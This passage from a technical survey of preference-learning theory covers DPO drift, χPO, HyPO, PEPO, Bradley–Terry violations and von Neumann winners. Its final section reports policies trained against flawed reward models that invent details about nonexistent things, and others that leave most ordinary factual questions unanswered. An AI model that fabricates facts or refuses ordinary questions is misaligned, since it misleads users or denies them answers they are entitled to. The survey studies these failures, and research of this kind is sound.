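If people compared every pair in the dataset often enough, DPO would stop overfitting to noisy labels, but it could still drift, which means moving probability to responses that appear in no comparison. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with both problems. Responses a, b and c have rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%. The only data is one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is lowest when b has probability zero, which is overfitting, since b would win 38% of such comparisons. The loss is equally low however the policy divides the remaining probability between a and c, as long as a gets some. A policy that gives c, the worst response, half the time therefore fits the data as well as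 one that always gives a.

### Drift with unlimited labels

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, show that accurate rewards on the compared responses do not prevent drift. In their example, the reference policy gives only y₁ and y₂ and never y₃. Let π* be the optimal policy under the KL penalty, which never gives y₃ either. Now shrink both of its probabilities by the same factor:

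π(y₁) = π*(y₁) · e^(−s/β), π(y₂) = π*(y₂) · e^(−s/β), π(y₃) = 1 − e^(−s/β).

The implicit reward β log(π/π_ref) is now too low by s on both compared responses, y₁ and y₂. With s = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this error is tiny, but the policy outputs y₃ 9.5% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, and so is its loss on the penalized objective. The DPO loss does not reflect even the small error, because it depends only on the difference between the implicit rewards of y₁ and y₂, which is correct for every s.

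Song and colleagues conclude that DPO needs all-policy coverage and prove that this is sufficient. If no policy's density ratio to the reference policy exceeds C, the suboptimality on the penalized objective is at most of order C times the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward. A language model gives every text some probability, so in practice the suboptimality is finite but can be large. If the reference policy gives y₃ probability e^(−100), the drifted policy loses about 0.9 reward units to the KL penalty alone.

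Two-stage RLHF avoids this failure if the learned rewards stay within a fixed range. When they differ by at most R_max, the optimal policy under the KL penalty raises no response's probability by more than a factor of e^(R_max/β). With R_max = 1 and β = 0.1, the probability of y₃ rises from e^(−100) to at most e^(−90). The drifted DPO policy gives y₃ an implicit reward of 9.8, far outside that range. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their example would also break RLHF if the reward model's outputs were unbounded, but developers routinely clip or normalize rewards.

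Their theorem for RLHF replaces C with the largest density ratio of any policy whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most R_max/β. As stated, this condition is hardly weaker than all-policy coverage. A policy that gives y₃ 10% of the time and otherwise follows the reference policy has a KL divergence of 9.7, below the limit of 10, and its density ratio is a tenth of the largest possible. But the proof uses the density ratios of only the learned and optimal policies, and neither ratio exceeds e^(R_max/β), or 22,000 in the example. RLHF therefore does have an advantage, though a factor of 22,000 is still too large for a useful guarantee.

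Moving probability away from the compared responses can also be correct. In another example from the same paper, three responses have the features (1, 0), (1/2, 1/2) and (0, 1), and the reference policy gives each with probability 1/3. Suppose people compare only the second with the third, and the second's reward is higher by 0.5. If the reward is linear in the features, the first response must be better still. At β = 0.1, DPO with a linear policy class lowers the probability of both compared responses and gives the first 99% of the time, which is optimal.

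### HyPO

DPO evaluates the policy only on compared responses, but enforcing a KL penalty takes samples from the current policy. Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which minimizes

− Σᵢ log σ(mᵢ) + λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where mᵢ is the implicit reward gap in comparison i. Training estimates the second term from fresh responses, which need neither labels nor a reward model.

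They tested HyPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and three random seeds:

| Model | DPO win rate | HyPO win rate | DPO KL divergence | HyPO KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | 42.2% | 46.4% | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 44.4% | 50.5% | 69.0 | 49.0 |

HyPO did better on both measures but still had a lower win rate than PPO. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate from 26.0% to 30.7%, against 28.4% for DPO. On the chat benchmark MT-Bench, it kept the original model's score of 8.1, while DPO lowered it to 7.75.

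The KL divergences remain very large. Since C^π is at least e^KL, a divergence of 27 implies a coverage coefficient above 500 billion. No coverage theorem gives a useful bound for such a policy, so the evidence for HyPO is empirical.

### Why a KL penalty is a weak guard

Suppose a response has a reference probability of 0.0001, and the reward model wrongly gives it a reward of 1 and everything else 0. The table shows how often the best penalized policy gives this response under a KL penalty and under a mixed penalty that adds a χ² term:

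| β | KL penalty | Mixed penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 0.09% |
| 0.01 | almost 100% | 1.0% |
| 0.001 | almost 100% | 9.9% |

At β = 0.1, the KL penalty allows the factor of 22,000 calculated above. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that under the mixed penalty the factor is at most of order 1 + R_max/β, which is 11 here. For the rare response in the table, it is 8.8. However, if the high reward were correct, a policy trained with the mixed penalty would make little use of it at β = 0.1.

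The χ² term works because it grows at the right rate. Let D(π) = (C^π − 1)/2, and let E be the reward model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the reference policy. By the earlier density-ratio bound, the reward model misjudges a policy's advantage over the reference policy by at most E√D(π). Now let π̂ maximize the learned value minus β · [D(π) + KL(π ‖ π_ref)]. For any comparison policy π*,

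J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E√D(π*) + β[ D(π*) + KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ] + [ E√D(π̂) − βD(π̂) ].

The last bracket is at most E²/(4β), however far π̂ moves from π_ref, because a penalty proportional to D eventually outgrows an error proportional to √D. With only a KL penalty, the bracket would be E√D(π̂) − β · KL(π̂ ‖ π_ref), and the penalty could be too small to offset the error because D can be exponentially larger than the KL divergence. Since the KL divergence is at most 2D, the best choice of β makes the whole bound at most 2.8 · E√D(π*), which depends on the coverage of the comparison policy π* but not on that of π̂.

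### χPO

Huang and colleagues turn the mixed penalty into a one-line change to DPO. Write z for π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x). The mixed penalty is the average of f(z) = (z − 1)²/2 + z log z over the reference policy's responses, and the derivative of f is z + log z. At the optimum, no small shift of probability between responses can help, so

r(x, y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for each prompt.

The constant cancels from reward gaps, as in DPO, so χPO (χ² preference optimization) uses the DPO loss with z + log z in place of log z. It also clips each reward gap to [−2R_max, 2R_max]. The log z term keeps every probability positive. With the χ² term alone, the optimal policy could give poor responses zero probability, where the formula for r no longer holds.

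Theorem 3.1 assumes that the policy class Π contains the optimal policy under the mixed penalty, and that no implicit reward gap exceeds V. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every comparison policy π*,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · [ V e^(2R_max) √(C^π* log(|Π|/δ)/n) + βC^π* + V² e^(4R_max) log(|Π|/δ)/(βn) ],

where c is a constant. With the best β, only the first term matters. That β depends on C^π*, which nobody knows, and choosing β without it replaces √C^π* with C^π*.

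An exponential factor is unavoidable for some offline datasets, as the earlier example with rewards of 10, 9 and 0 showed, but the exponent here is larger than necessary. For a separate reward model with a fixed range, the careful finite-class argument gives E² of at most about 10κ log(|R|/δ)/n, where κ is about e^(R_max). Combining this with the bound above reduces the factor from e^(2R_max) to about e^(R_max/2), or from about 22,000 to 12 when R_max = 5.

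In the experiments, Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts, and GPT-4o compared the results with the summaries in the dataset:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
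| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At its best setting, DPO was about as good as χPO, but χPO tolerated a small β and long training much better. Part of this advantage comes from comparing the methods at equal β, where the mixed penalty is stronger. The researchers also tuned two extra parameters for χPO, and most runs appear to have replaced z with z^(1/4), which was easier to optimize. The theorem does not cover that version, though Huang and colleagues expect a similar guarantee with a slower rate.

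### Does a supervised loss make DPO safe?

A simpler correction adds a term that trains the policy to imitate responses from a chosen distribution, such as the preferred responses or those of the reference policy:

− Σᵢ log σ(mᵢ) − αβ · E[ log π(y | x) ].

In *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) derive this term from pessimism. They fix the reward's zero point by requiring the reward to average zero under the chosen distribution. The highest penalized value any policy can reach under a reward r is then −β times the average of log(π_r/π_ref) over that distribution. Penalizing reward functions for which this value is high therefore amounts to training the policy to imitate responses from that distribution. The term is XPO's exploration bonus with the opposite sign.

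In the example with one comparison, imitating the preferred response makes the policy always give response a. That stops the drift to c but not the overfitting, since the policy would always give b if b had won the comparison.

Liu and colleagues prove a guarantee of order C²√(N/n) for general reward classes, where C measures the coverage of the comparison policy alone and N is the complexity of the reward class. Their proof concerns a game in which an adversary chooses the reward function after seeing the policy. The practical loss corresponds to the reverse order, in which the adversary chooses the reward function first and the policy then maximizes it. The two orders are equivalent if the reward class is convex, meaning it contains the average of any two of its members. Linear classes are convex, but classes of neural networks generally are not.

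Huang and colleagues built a counterexample from this gap. One prompt has a safe response with probability 1/2 and reward 1/2, two rare responses with probability 1/(2n) each, and a common response with reward 0. The reward class contains two functions, each giving reward 1 to a different rare response and 0 to the other. When n is large, about 14% of datasets with n comparisons contain neither rare response. Both functions then fit the labels equally well and, by symmetry, have the same supervised term, so the learner may pick the wrong one. If it does and β is at most 1/(2 log n), the policy gives a response with reward 0 about half the time or more. A convex class would also contain the average of the two functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of 1/2. The supervised term would select that average, and the policy would give the safe response.

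On this prompt alone, β = 1/log n would reduce the loss to about 1/√n. Huang and colleagues therefore add a second prompt on which the safe response is better by only log 2/(2 log n), a gap that has little effect on the policy when β is large. With both prompts, DPO loses at least order 1/log n for every β, with or without the supervised term, while the bound for χPO shrinks as 1/√n. With a million comparisons and the bad draw described above, DPO loses 0.0057 at its best β, and χPO loses 0.00006 at β = 0.001. The difference refutes a general single-policy guarantee for DPO with the supervised term, but a loss of 0.0057 would rarely matter in practice when rewards range from 0 to 1.

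Researchers also disagree about what Cen and colleagues proved for linear rewards. Huang and colleagues count the result as a single-policy guarantee, but Barla, Nevali and colleagues point to a factor in the bound that depends on all policies (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026).

### PEPO: when nobody knows where the responses came from

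χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the compared responses. Developers often train on responses from other models instead. The public UltraFeedback dataset, for example, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot compute. Barla and colleagues designed PEPO (pessimistic ensemble-based preference optimization) for this situation.

PEPO splits the dataset into L equal parts and trains a separate policy on each with a slightly more cautious DPO loss. It then gives each response its lowest probability under any of these policies and rescales the results to add up to 1. A low probability relative to the reference policy corresponds to a low implicit reward, so this is pessimism over the ensemble. Leaving out a correction for each prompt, two policies might combine as follows:

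| Response | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Minimum | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 50% | 50% | 83% |
| B | 35% | 5% | 5% | 8% |
| C | 5% | 45% | 5% | 8% |

PEPO can sample responses without summing the minimums over all possible texts, which would be infeasible. It draws a response from one of the policies, keeps it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response, and otherwise tries again. In this example, it keeps 60% of the draws. Sampling takes longer when the policies disagree more.

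In the tabular case with |X| prompts and |A| responses, Barla and colleagues prove that the suboptimality on the penalized objective is at most of order

√( C* · e^(R_max) · |X||A|² · log(1/δ) / n ),

up to logarithms, where C* measures how well the unknown data distribution covers the comparison policy. They also prove a bound of order 1/(βn), which is better for large β but uses the worst-case density ratio. The price is the factor |A|², which makes the bound useless for free text. The theorem also sets L to about 3.5 log(|X||A|²/δ). That is 35 policies for ten prompts with ten responses each, but more than 7,500 for texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Moreover, like an ensemble of reward models, the policies could all overrate the same response, because the training loss does not depend on responses that appear in no comparison.

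In the main experiments, Barla and colleagues used a handful of policies and took the minimum token by token, which is faster but outside the theorem. They trained on UltraFeedback and measured how often each method beat the initial model on AlpacaEval 2, each at its best epoch:

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO with supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
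| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

Plain DPO improved for a few epochs and then declined, while PEPO stayed stable with an ensemble of two or three policies. Stopping DPO at the lowest validation loss did not select its best checkpoint. On Mistral and a similar model, larger ensembles did worse because each policy had less data.

### Coverage of one policy and the shape of the loss

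Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, prove a guarantee for DPO, IPO and related methods that assumes coverage of only one policy, the one that minimizes the expected loss on every possible pair. This does not contradict Song and colleagues, because Agarwal and colleagues assume that all log-probabilities lie within a fixed range. Their benchmark policy therefore gives every response some probability, and covering it requires data on every response. Their error measure, the KL divergence of the benchmark from the learned policy, also penalizes drift only lightly, so the policy that gives y₃ 9.5% of the time has an error of only 0.1.

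Their bound gets worse as the loss becomes flatter. This favors IPO's squared loss, which has constant curvature, over DPO's logistic loss. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters to summarize posts and used a Gemini model to judge the summaries. DPO's summaries were best after about 2,000 steps and then became much worse, while IPO's stayed good. By the end, the average gap in log-ratios was 73 for DPO and 4.7 for IPO. The shorter runs in the previous section showed no consistent advantage for IPO, so its benefit may appear mainly when training continues for too long.

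### When the reward class and the policy class differ

DPO and two-stage RLHF search equivalent classes only if every reward function in one corresponds to a policy in the other. If the classes differ in size, the smaller one needs fewer labels. Two-stage RLHF needs labels only for the reward model, so it has an advantage when the reward class is smaller than the policy class. For example, if the reward has 100 unknown weights and the policy class has 4,096, the linear bounds require about 41 times as many comparisons for DPO. This advantage largely disappears when developers build the reward model and the policy from networks of similar size.

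Misspecification can matter more. Suppose a prompt has a short, a medium and a long response, and only the medium one is good, with reward 1 against 0 for the others. The policy class can only adjust for length:

π_θ(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(θ · length(y)), with lengths 1, 2 and 3.

The table shows the result at β = 0.1 with unlimited comparisons of responses from the reference policy.

| Policy | Short | Medium | Long |
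|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 70% | 25% | 5% |
| Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward | 38% | 39% | 23% |
| DPO | 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

DPO ends up far worse than the reference policy. At the penalized optimum, βθ is the slope of a regression of reward on length over the policy's own responses. DPO fits roughly the same regression over the reference policy's responses, which are mostly short, so it learns that longer responses are better.

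The result reverses if the reward model can only score length, as in the earlier example of misspecification. Two-stage RLHF then produces the long response 96% of the time, while DPO with an unrestricted policy class almost always produces the medium response.

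## When human labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model

In the length example in the previous section, the policy class was misspecified, but people's choices still followed the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. When choices don't follow this model, no reward function explains them, however large the reward class. Maximum likelihood still returns a reward, but that reward depends on which pairs people compared.

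### When some reward fits the choices

Human labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly when there is a positive score h(x, y) such that, on every compared pair, the odds that y beats y′ equal h(x, y)/h(x, y′) (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). The reward is then log h.

Odds therefore multiply along a chain. In the earlier example with win rates of 70%, 80% and 90.3%, the odds are 7/3, 4 and their product, 28/3, so a reward fits. If the last rate were 85%, majorities would still rank the three outcomes in the same order, but no reward would fit.

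The condition can fail only when comparisons form a loop. A dataset with two responses per prompt has no loops, so an unrestricted reward can fit any choice probabilities in it. The violation appears only when the reward model shares weights across prompts or when people compare more than two responses to a prompt.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove that a Bradley–Terry model always fits if, for each prompt, the winner and the loser are drawn independently from two distributions p₊ and p₋, with log(p₊/p₋) as the fitted reward. If a developer takes every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one, the Bradley–Terry model fits perfectly even though no person has judged anything. A good fit therefore does not prove that people have a hidden reward.

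They suggest testing for this independence and warn about pairs in which the winner is an edited version of the loser. However, independence is sufficient but not necessary. If a developer draws two responses and people then choose between them according to the Bradley–Terry model, the winner and loser generally depend on each other, and the true reward still fits. So a failed independence test is weak evidence against the model.

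### The nearest reward depends on the sampled pairs

Let p be the true probability that the first response in a pair wins, and q the probability under a reward r. Pukdee and colleagues show that the expected loss is a constant plus a positive multiple of the average, over compared pairs, of

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This is the KL divergence between the true and the fitted choice probabilities. With unlimited data, the MLE is therefore the reward in the class with the smallest average divergence, with each pair weighted by how often people compared it. If some reward in the class fits exactly, the weights don't matter, because the divergence can be zero on every pair. Otherwise, the weights determine which pairs the MLE fits more closely.

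Three responses can form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time. When both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows that each response's fitted average win rate against a random draw must equal its true one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that an unrestricted reward ranks responses by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score.

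| Sampling shares of A, B, C | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Top response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | Tie |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 | A |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | B |
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 0 | −0.33 | 0.33 | C |

The response that beats the most common one gets the highest fitted reward. In the second row, A wins 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 58% of its comparisons. Under the fitted reward, A has a 66% chance of beating C, but the true probability is 30%. People's preferences are the same in every row. Near-duplicates have the same effect as sampling shares, so if a model paraphrases B many times, A's fitted reward rises.

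Collecting new data can make matters worse. If the second row is the reference policy and β = 0.1, the penalized policy gives A about 90% of the time. If the learner then discards its old data and refits on pairs from this policy, C becomes the top response, because C beats A. B becomes the top response in the next round and A in the round after that, so training never converges.

Much of the estimation theory still holds, but for a different parameter. In the linear case, this is θ†, the weight vector with the lowest expected loss on the compared pairs. The curvature step in the proof of Lemma 3.1 does not use the labels, and the label noise is no larger than before, so the lemma gives the same bound on the distance from θ̂ to θ† as it gave for θ*. The policy theorems weaken more, because they can only show that a policy scores well under θ†, which is no longer anyone's true reward and would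 change with a different choice of pairs.

Sharing weights can also make the fitted reward contradict a unanimous preference. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem by Ge and colleagues that, for linear rewards, there are a set of responses and a population for which the fitted reward ranks one response above another even though every annotator prefers the second. An unrestricted reward never does this when people compare all pairs.

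### What real labels show

Annotators often rate similar items inconsistently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared the ratings that the same annotator gave to two very similar items, and counted a difference of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale as an inconsistency. They found inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 pairs (35.7%) in PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings.

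The PluriHarms figure includes prompts that differ in how harmful they are, so some of the differences in ratings are legitimate. On the three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent, the two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of 281 observations and by more than 30 points in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to one wording of a request to sabotage a nuclear reactor and 0 to another. In PRISM, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

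These are ratings, and an annotator whose ratings drift may still compare two responses reliably. The Bradley–Terry model also predicts some self-contradiction. If one response's reward is higher by 1, a person who judges the same pair twice, independently, gives different answers 39% of the time.

Errors that push in one direction are a bigger problem, because collecting more labels does not average them out. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average, and removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The rating scale may explain part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

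Disagreement between people is just as common, but it is not in itself evidence against the model either, because noisy labels limit the accuracy of any predictor. If labelers choose independently with the same probabilities and agree as often as InstructGPT's did (72.6%), even a perfect predictor is right only 73% to 84% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread over the pairs. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of labels correctly and takes this as a sign that human preferences are too complicated for the model, but noisy labels also lower that figure.

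A preference cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, would contradict the Bradley–Terry model, but there is little evidence about cycles in language-model data. To show that human preferences can be intransitive, Wang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 psychology experiments, not a rate measured on model outputs. The usual ways of collecting labels also hide cycles. A person who ranks nine responses cannot produce a cycle, because a ranking puts them in a single order, and a cycle cannot appear with only two responses per prompt. If three responses are equally good and people compare each pair once, chance alone produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so showing that a real cycle exists takes many labels on each of the three pairs.

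### Pooling people who want different things

People's pooled choices may not follow the Bradley–Terry model even if each person's choices follow it exactly. Suppose each label comes from a random annotator, and 40% of annotators give responses A, B and C rewards of 10, 5 and 0, while the other 60% give them 0, 1.1 and 2.2. The two groups rank the responses in opposite orders, and the smaller group has stronger preferences.

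| Comparison | Smaller group | Larger group | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 99.3% | 25% | 54.7% |
| B beats C | 99.3% | 25% | 54.7% |
| C beats A | 0.005% | 90% | 54.0% |

The pooled choices form a cycle, although neither group's choices do. The cycle arises because the logistic curve flattens out at large gaps. Doubling the gap from 5 to 10 hardly changes the smaller group's vote, but doubling it from 1.1 to 2.2 raises the larger group's vote from 75% to 90%.

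The average reward over all annotators is 4.0 for A, 2.7 for B and 1.3 for C. If people compare all pairs equally often, maximum likelihood ranks A first, but its estimated reward for A is only 0.01 higher than for B, compared with a gap of 1.3 in average reward. If 60% of the sampled responses are A and the rest are split evenly between B and C, maximum likelihood ranks C first, even though C has the lowest average reward.

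A better estimator cannot fix this problem from pooled choices alone. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce identical win rates and still differ in which response has the higher average reward, unless the curve that links reward gaps to choices is a straight line. A dataset is more useful if it records who gave each label. They describe results showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons from each person are enough to identify the mix of reward functions in the population, while one is not.

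### The von Neumann winner

If no reward explains the choices, "the policy with the highest reward" has no meaning, and the theory needs another target. The usual choice is the von Neumann winner, a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons with every other policy. Formally, it maximizes

min over π′ of P(π beats π′),

where each policy draws one response and a random annotator picks the better one. Such a policy always exists if it may randomize, by von Neumann's theorem on two-player games. If a single response beats every other, the winner gives that response. In the 70% cycle, it gives each response a third of the time. In the two-group example, it gives A, B and C with probabilities of 35%, 30% and 35%, and an average reward of 2.7. That is less than always giving A, but it does not depend on which pairs people compared.

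When a reward exists and each choice has one certain outcome, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest reward. When outcomes are random, the two can differ. In an example from Xu and colleagues, one policy earns 1 a tenth of the time and the other always earns 0.01. The second policy is the von Neumann winner if the judge makes no errors.

Wang and colleagues find this policy by turning the problem into a two-player game. Each player acts in its own copy of the environment, which the other player cannot see. A person compares the two finished trajectories, and the winner scores 1 and the loser 0. At an equilibrium, where neither player gains by switching policies, both players are using a von Neumann winner.

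If the comparison depends only on the final state, each player can run an existing algorithm for environments whose rewards change from episode to episode. With |S| states, |A| actions and H steps, on the order of |S|²|A|H³/ε² rounds suffice to find a policy that no opponent beats more than 50% + ε/2 of the time. With d linear features, the bound is on the order of d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷, so halving ε takes 128 times as many rounds. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the number of rounds again grows as 1/ε², multiplied by the eluder dimension of the class of preference functions and the log of the class's size, plus a similar term for the environment. Every round needs a human judgment, whereas the Preference-to-Reward interface could skip most of these judgments.

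Ye and colleagues study the version for language models, in which both players pay a KL penalty. Their offline algorithm fits a preference function, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns a win probability. Like FREEHAND, it then picks the policy with the best worst case, here over opponents as well as plausible functions. With N candidate functions and n comparisons, the shortfall in penalized win probability is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

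√( 32 · C · log(N/δ) / n ).

With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.1 takes about 54,000 · C comparisons. The bound has no factor of κ, because the algorithm never converts probabilities into rewards. The difficult term is C, which measures how well the data cover the winning policy paired with every possible opponent.

Their online algorithm collects such pairs itself. One policy plays the equilibrium of the fitted game, and a second chooses responses where the fit is most uncertain. The number of rounds is about twice a measure related to the eluder dimension. If that measure is 10, the same settings give 20 rounds of about 740,000 comparisons each, so the theorem is more useful for understanding how the number of comparisons grows than for planning how many to collect.

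Huang and colleagues, who designed χPO, proved that offline learners need this stronger kind of coverage, not just coverage of the winning policy. For example, suppose the data compare only A with B, and each wins half the time. In one world, A beats C 75% of the time and C always beats B, so A is a von Neumann winner. In another, A and B swap roles. The data cover the winner well in both worlds, but the learner cannot tell from them which world it is in. Whatever mixture of the three responses it picks, in one of the worlds some opponent beats that mixture at least 58% of the time. This could not happen if the preferences came from a reward, because a tie between A and B would then mean that they do equally well against C.

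### How large a violation the bounds tolerate

The Bradley–Terry model has far fewer unknowns than a general preference function. For nine responses, it has eight free reward differences, while a general preference function has 36 free win probabilities. Even when the model is wrong, training on the nearest reward raises the probability of responses with higher average win rates against the reference policy, provided that people compare pairs from that policy, the reward class is unrestricted and data are unlimited. The trained policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with the reference policy at any β, even if the preferences contain cycles. It may still win less than half of its comparisons with some third policy, which cannot happen to the von Neumann winner.

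In a 2024 test, Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same starting model and data. On the benchmark RewardBench, they scored as follows:

| Starting model | Method | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | Bradley–Terry | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma 2B | General preference | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
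| Llama 3 8B | Bradley–Terry | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | General preference | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The general model was clearly better only at reasoning. This may be because it takes both solutions as input and can detect where they differ, rather than because it can represent cyclic preferences.

For linear rewards, the proof of Lemma 3.1 shows that if the true choice probabilities differ from those of some reward by ε (root mean square), the bound on the error in reward gaps rises by 2κε. More data do not reduce this term. Label noise adds about 2κ√(d/(4n)) for d features and n comparisons. With 4,096 features and 33,000 comparisons, the square root is 0.18, so a violation of five percentage points (ε = 0.05) adds less than a third as much as the noise. For a violation of that size, the two terms are equal at about 410,000 comparisons. With fewer comparisons,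 collecting more labels lowers the bound more than replacing the model does.

This calculation concerns distance from the nearest reward, which may not be the reward that matters. In the two-group example with equal sampling, the nearest reward predicts each win rate to within 4.5 percentage points, yet it gives A and B almost the same value when the average gap between them is 1.3.

Online learners face a sharper limit. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, assume an ideal judge who follows a known choice curve and M sources of labels that deviate from it. Over K episodes, the deviations of each source's choice probabilities add up to at most ω. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons about which it is uncertain, and its regret, measured in win probability against a fixed reference policy, is of order

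√(K/M) + ω,

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this rate in the worst case.

With 10,000 episodes and four sources, the first term is 50. An average deviation of half a percentage point makes ω equal to 50 as well, and if the deviation is larger, extra annotators with the same bias help little. A constant deviation of five points can lower the win probability by up to about five points per episode, however many episodes there are. In the worst case, regret per episode can go to zero only if the average deviation does too.

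Ignoring the deviations can lead to much higher regret. Shi and colleagues construct a problem in which a standard optimistic learner that treats all labels as unbiased has regret of order ω√K, up to the maximum of K. In the example with ω = 50, this is half the maximum, whereas the weighted algorithm's bound is about 100.

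## When language models do not meet the other assumptions

Besides assuming that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, the theorems make five assumptions that language-model training does not meet: fixed features, a reward class that contains the true reward, prompts from a single distribution, comparisons that cover a good policy, and exact optimization. Even where the assumptions hold, many of the bounds are too large to be useful with realistic numbers, so they do not explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

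### Fixed features

With 4,096 features, 160,000 independent comparisons and reward differences of up to 5, the bound in Lemma 3.1 is too loose to be informative. If the constant C is 1 and the terms in δ and λ are ignored, the lemma bounds the root-mean-square error in reward gaps by κ√(4,096/160,000) = 0.16κ. At this reward scale κ is 150, so the bound is 24, but the reward gaps given by two reward functions within the allowed range can never differ by more than 10 on any pair. Lowering the bound to 0.5 would take about 370 million comparisons, or 2.5 million with the refined analyses that replace κ by √κ.

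The factor of 150 comes from assuming that every comparison has a gap of 5. If every gap were 1.6, the typical value estimated for InstructGPT, the large-sample error would be about 0.43. A reward model with that error would be useful on familiar pairs.

All these figures take the features as given, although developers usually train the whole network end to end, as Liu and colleagues describe.

Better features do not guarantee a better fit. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example in which three responses form a cycle, each beating the next two thirds of the time. A representation that records only one of their two binary features cannot separate the first response from the third. Recording both features separates all three, but no reward fits a cycle. When all pairs are sampled equally often, the best prediction is 50% for every pair with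 either representation, so the loss is the same. The paper also proves a lower bound on the excess loss for representations of any dimension.

### The reward class and the prompts

Realizability requires a reward model that can express whatever people judge by, including whether a claim is true. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained reward models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on comparisons labeled by two 8-billion-parameter reward models. They used the average score of the two larger models, the gold reward, as a proxy for true quality. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a factual question, the small models scored responses that adopted it about the same as other responses, although the gold reward for responses that adopted it was 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower. The small models may lack the knowledge to recognize a wrong answer, or they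 may have had too little relevant training data, since few of the training prompts contained a false premise.

The error in the theorems is an average over the prompts used to collect the comparisons. If one kind of question makes up 0.1% of those prompts and 5% of what users ask, its squared error counts 50 times as much in use as in training. Wang and colleagues tested policies on unfamiliar prompts by asking them about roughly 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. They also asked the policies 300 ordinary factual questions.

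| Policy | Reward model | Ordinary questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before RLHF) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | none (before RLHF) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

The two reward models had the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, 79.8%, but led to opposite failures. Policies trained against the Qwen model made things up, while those trained against the Llama model typically told users how to look up the answer.

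### Coverage over 200 tokens

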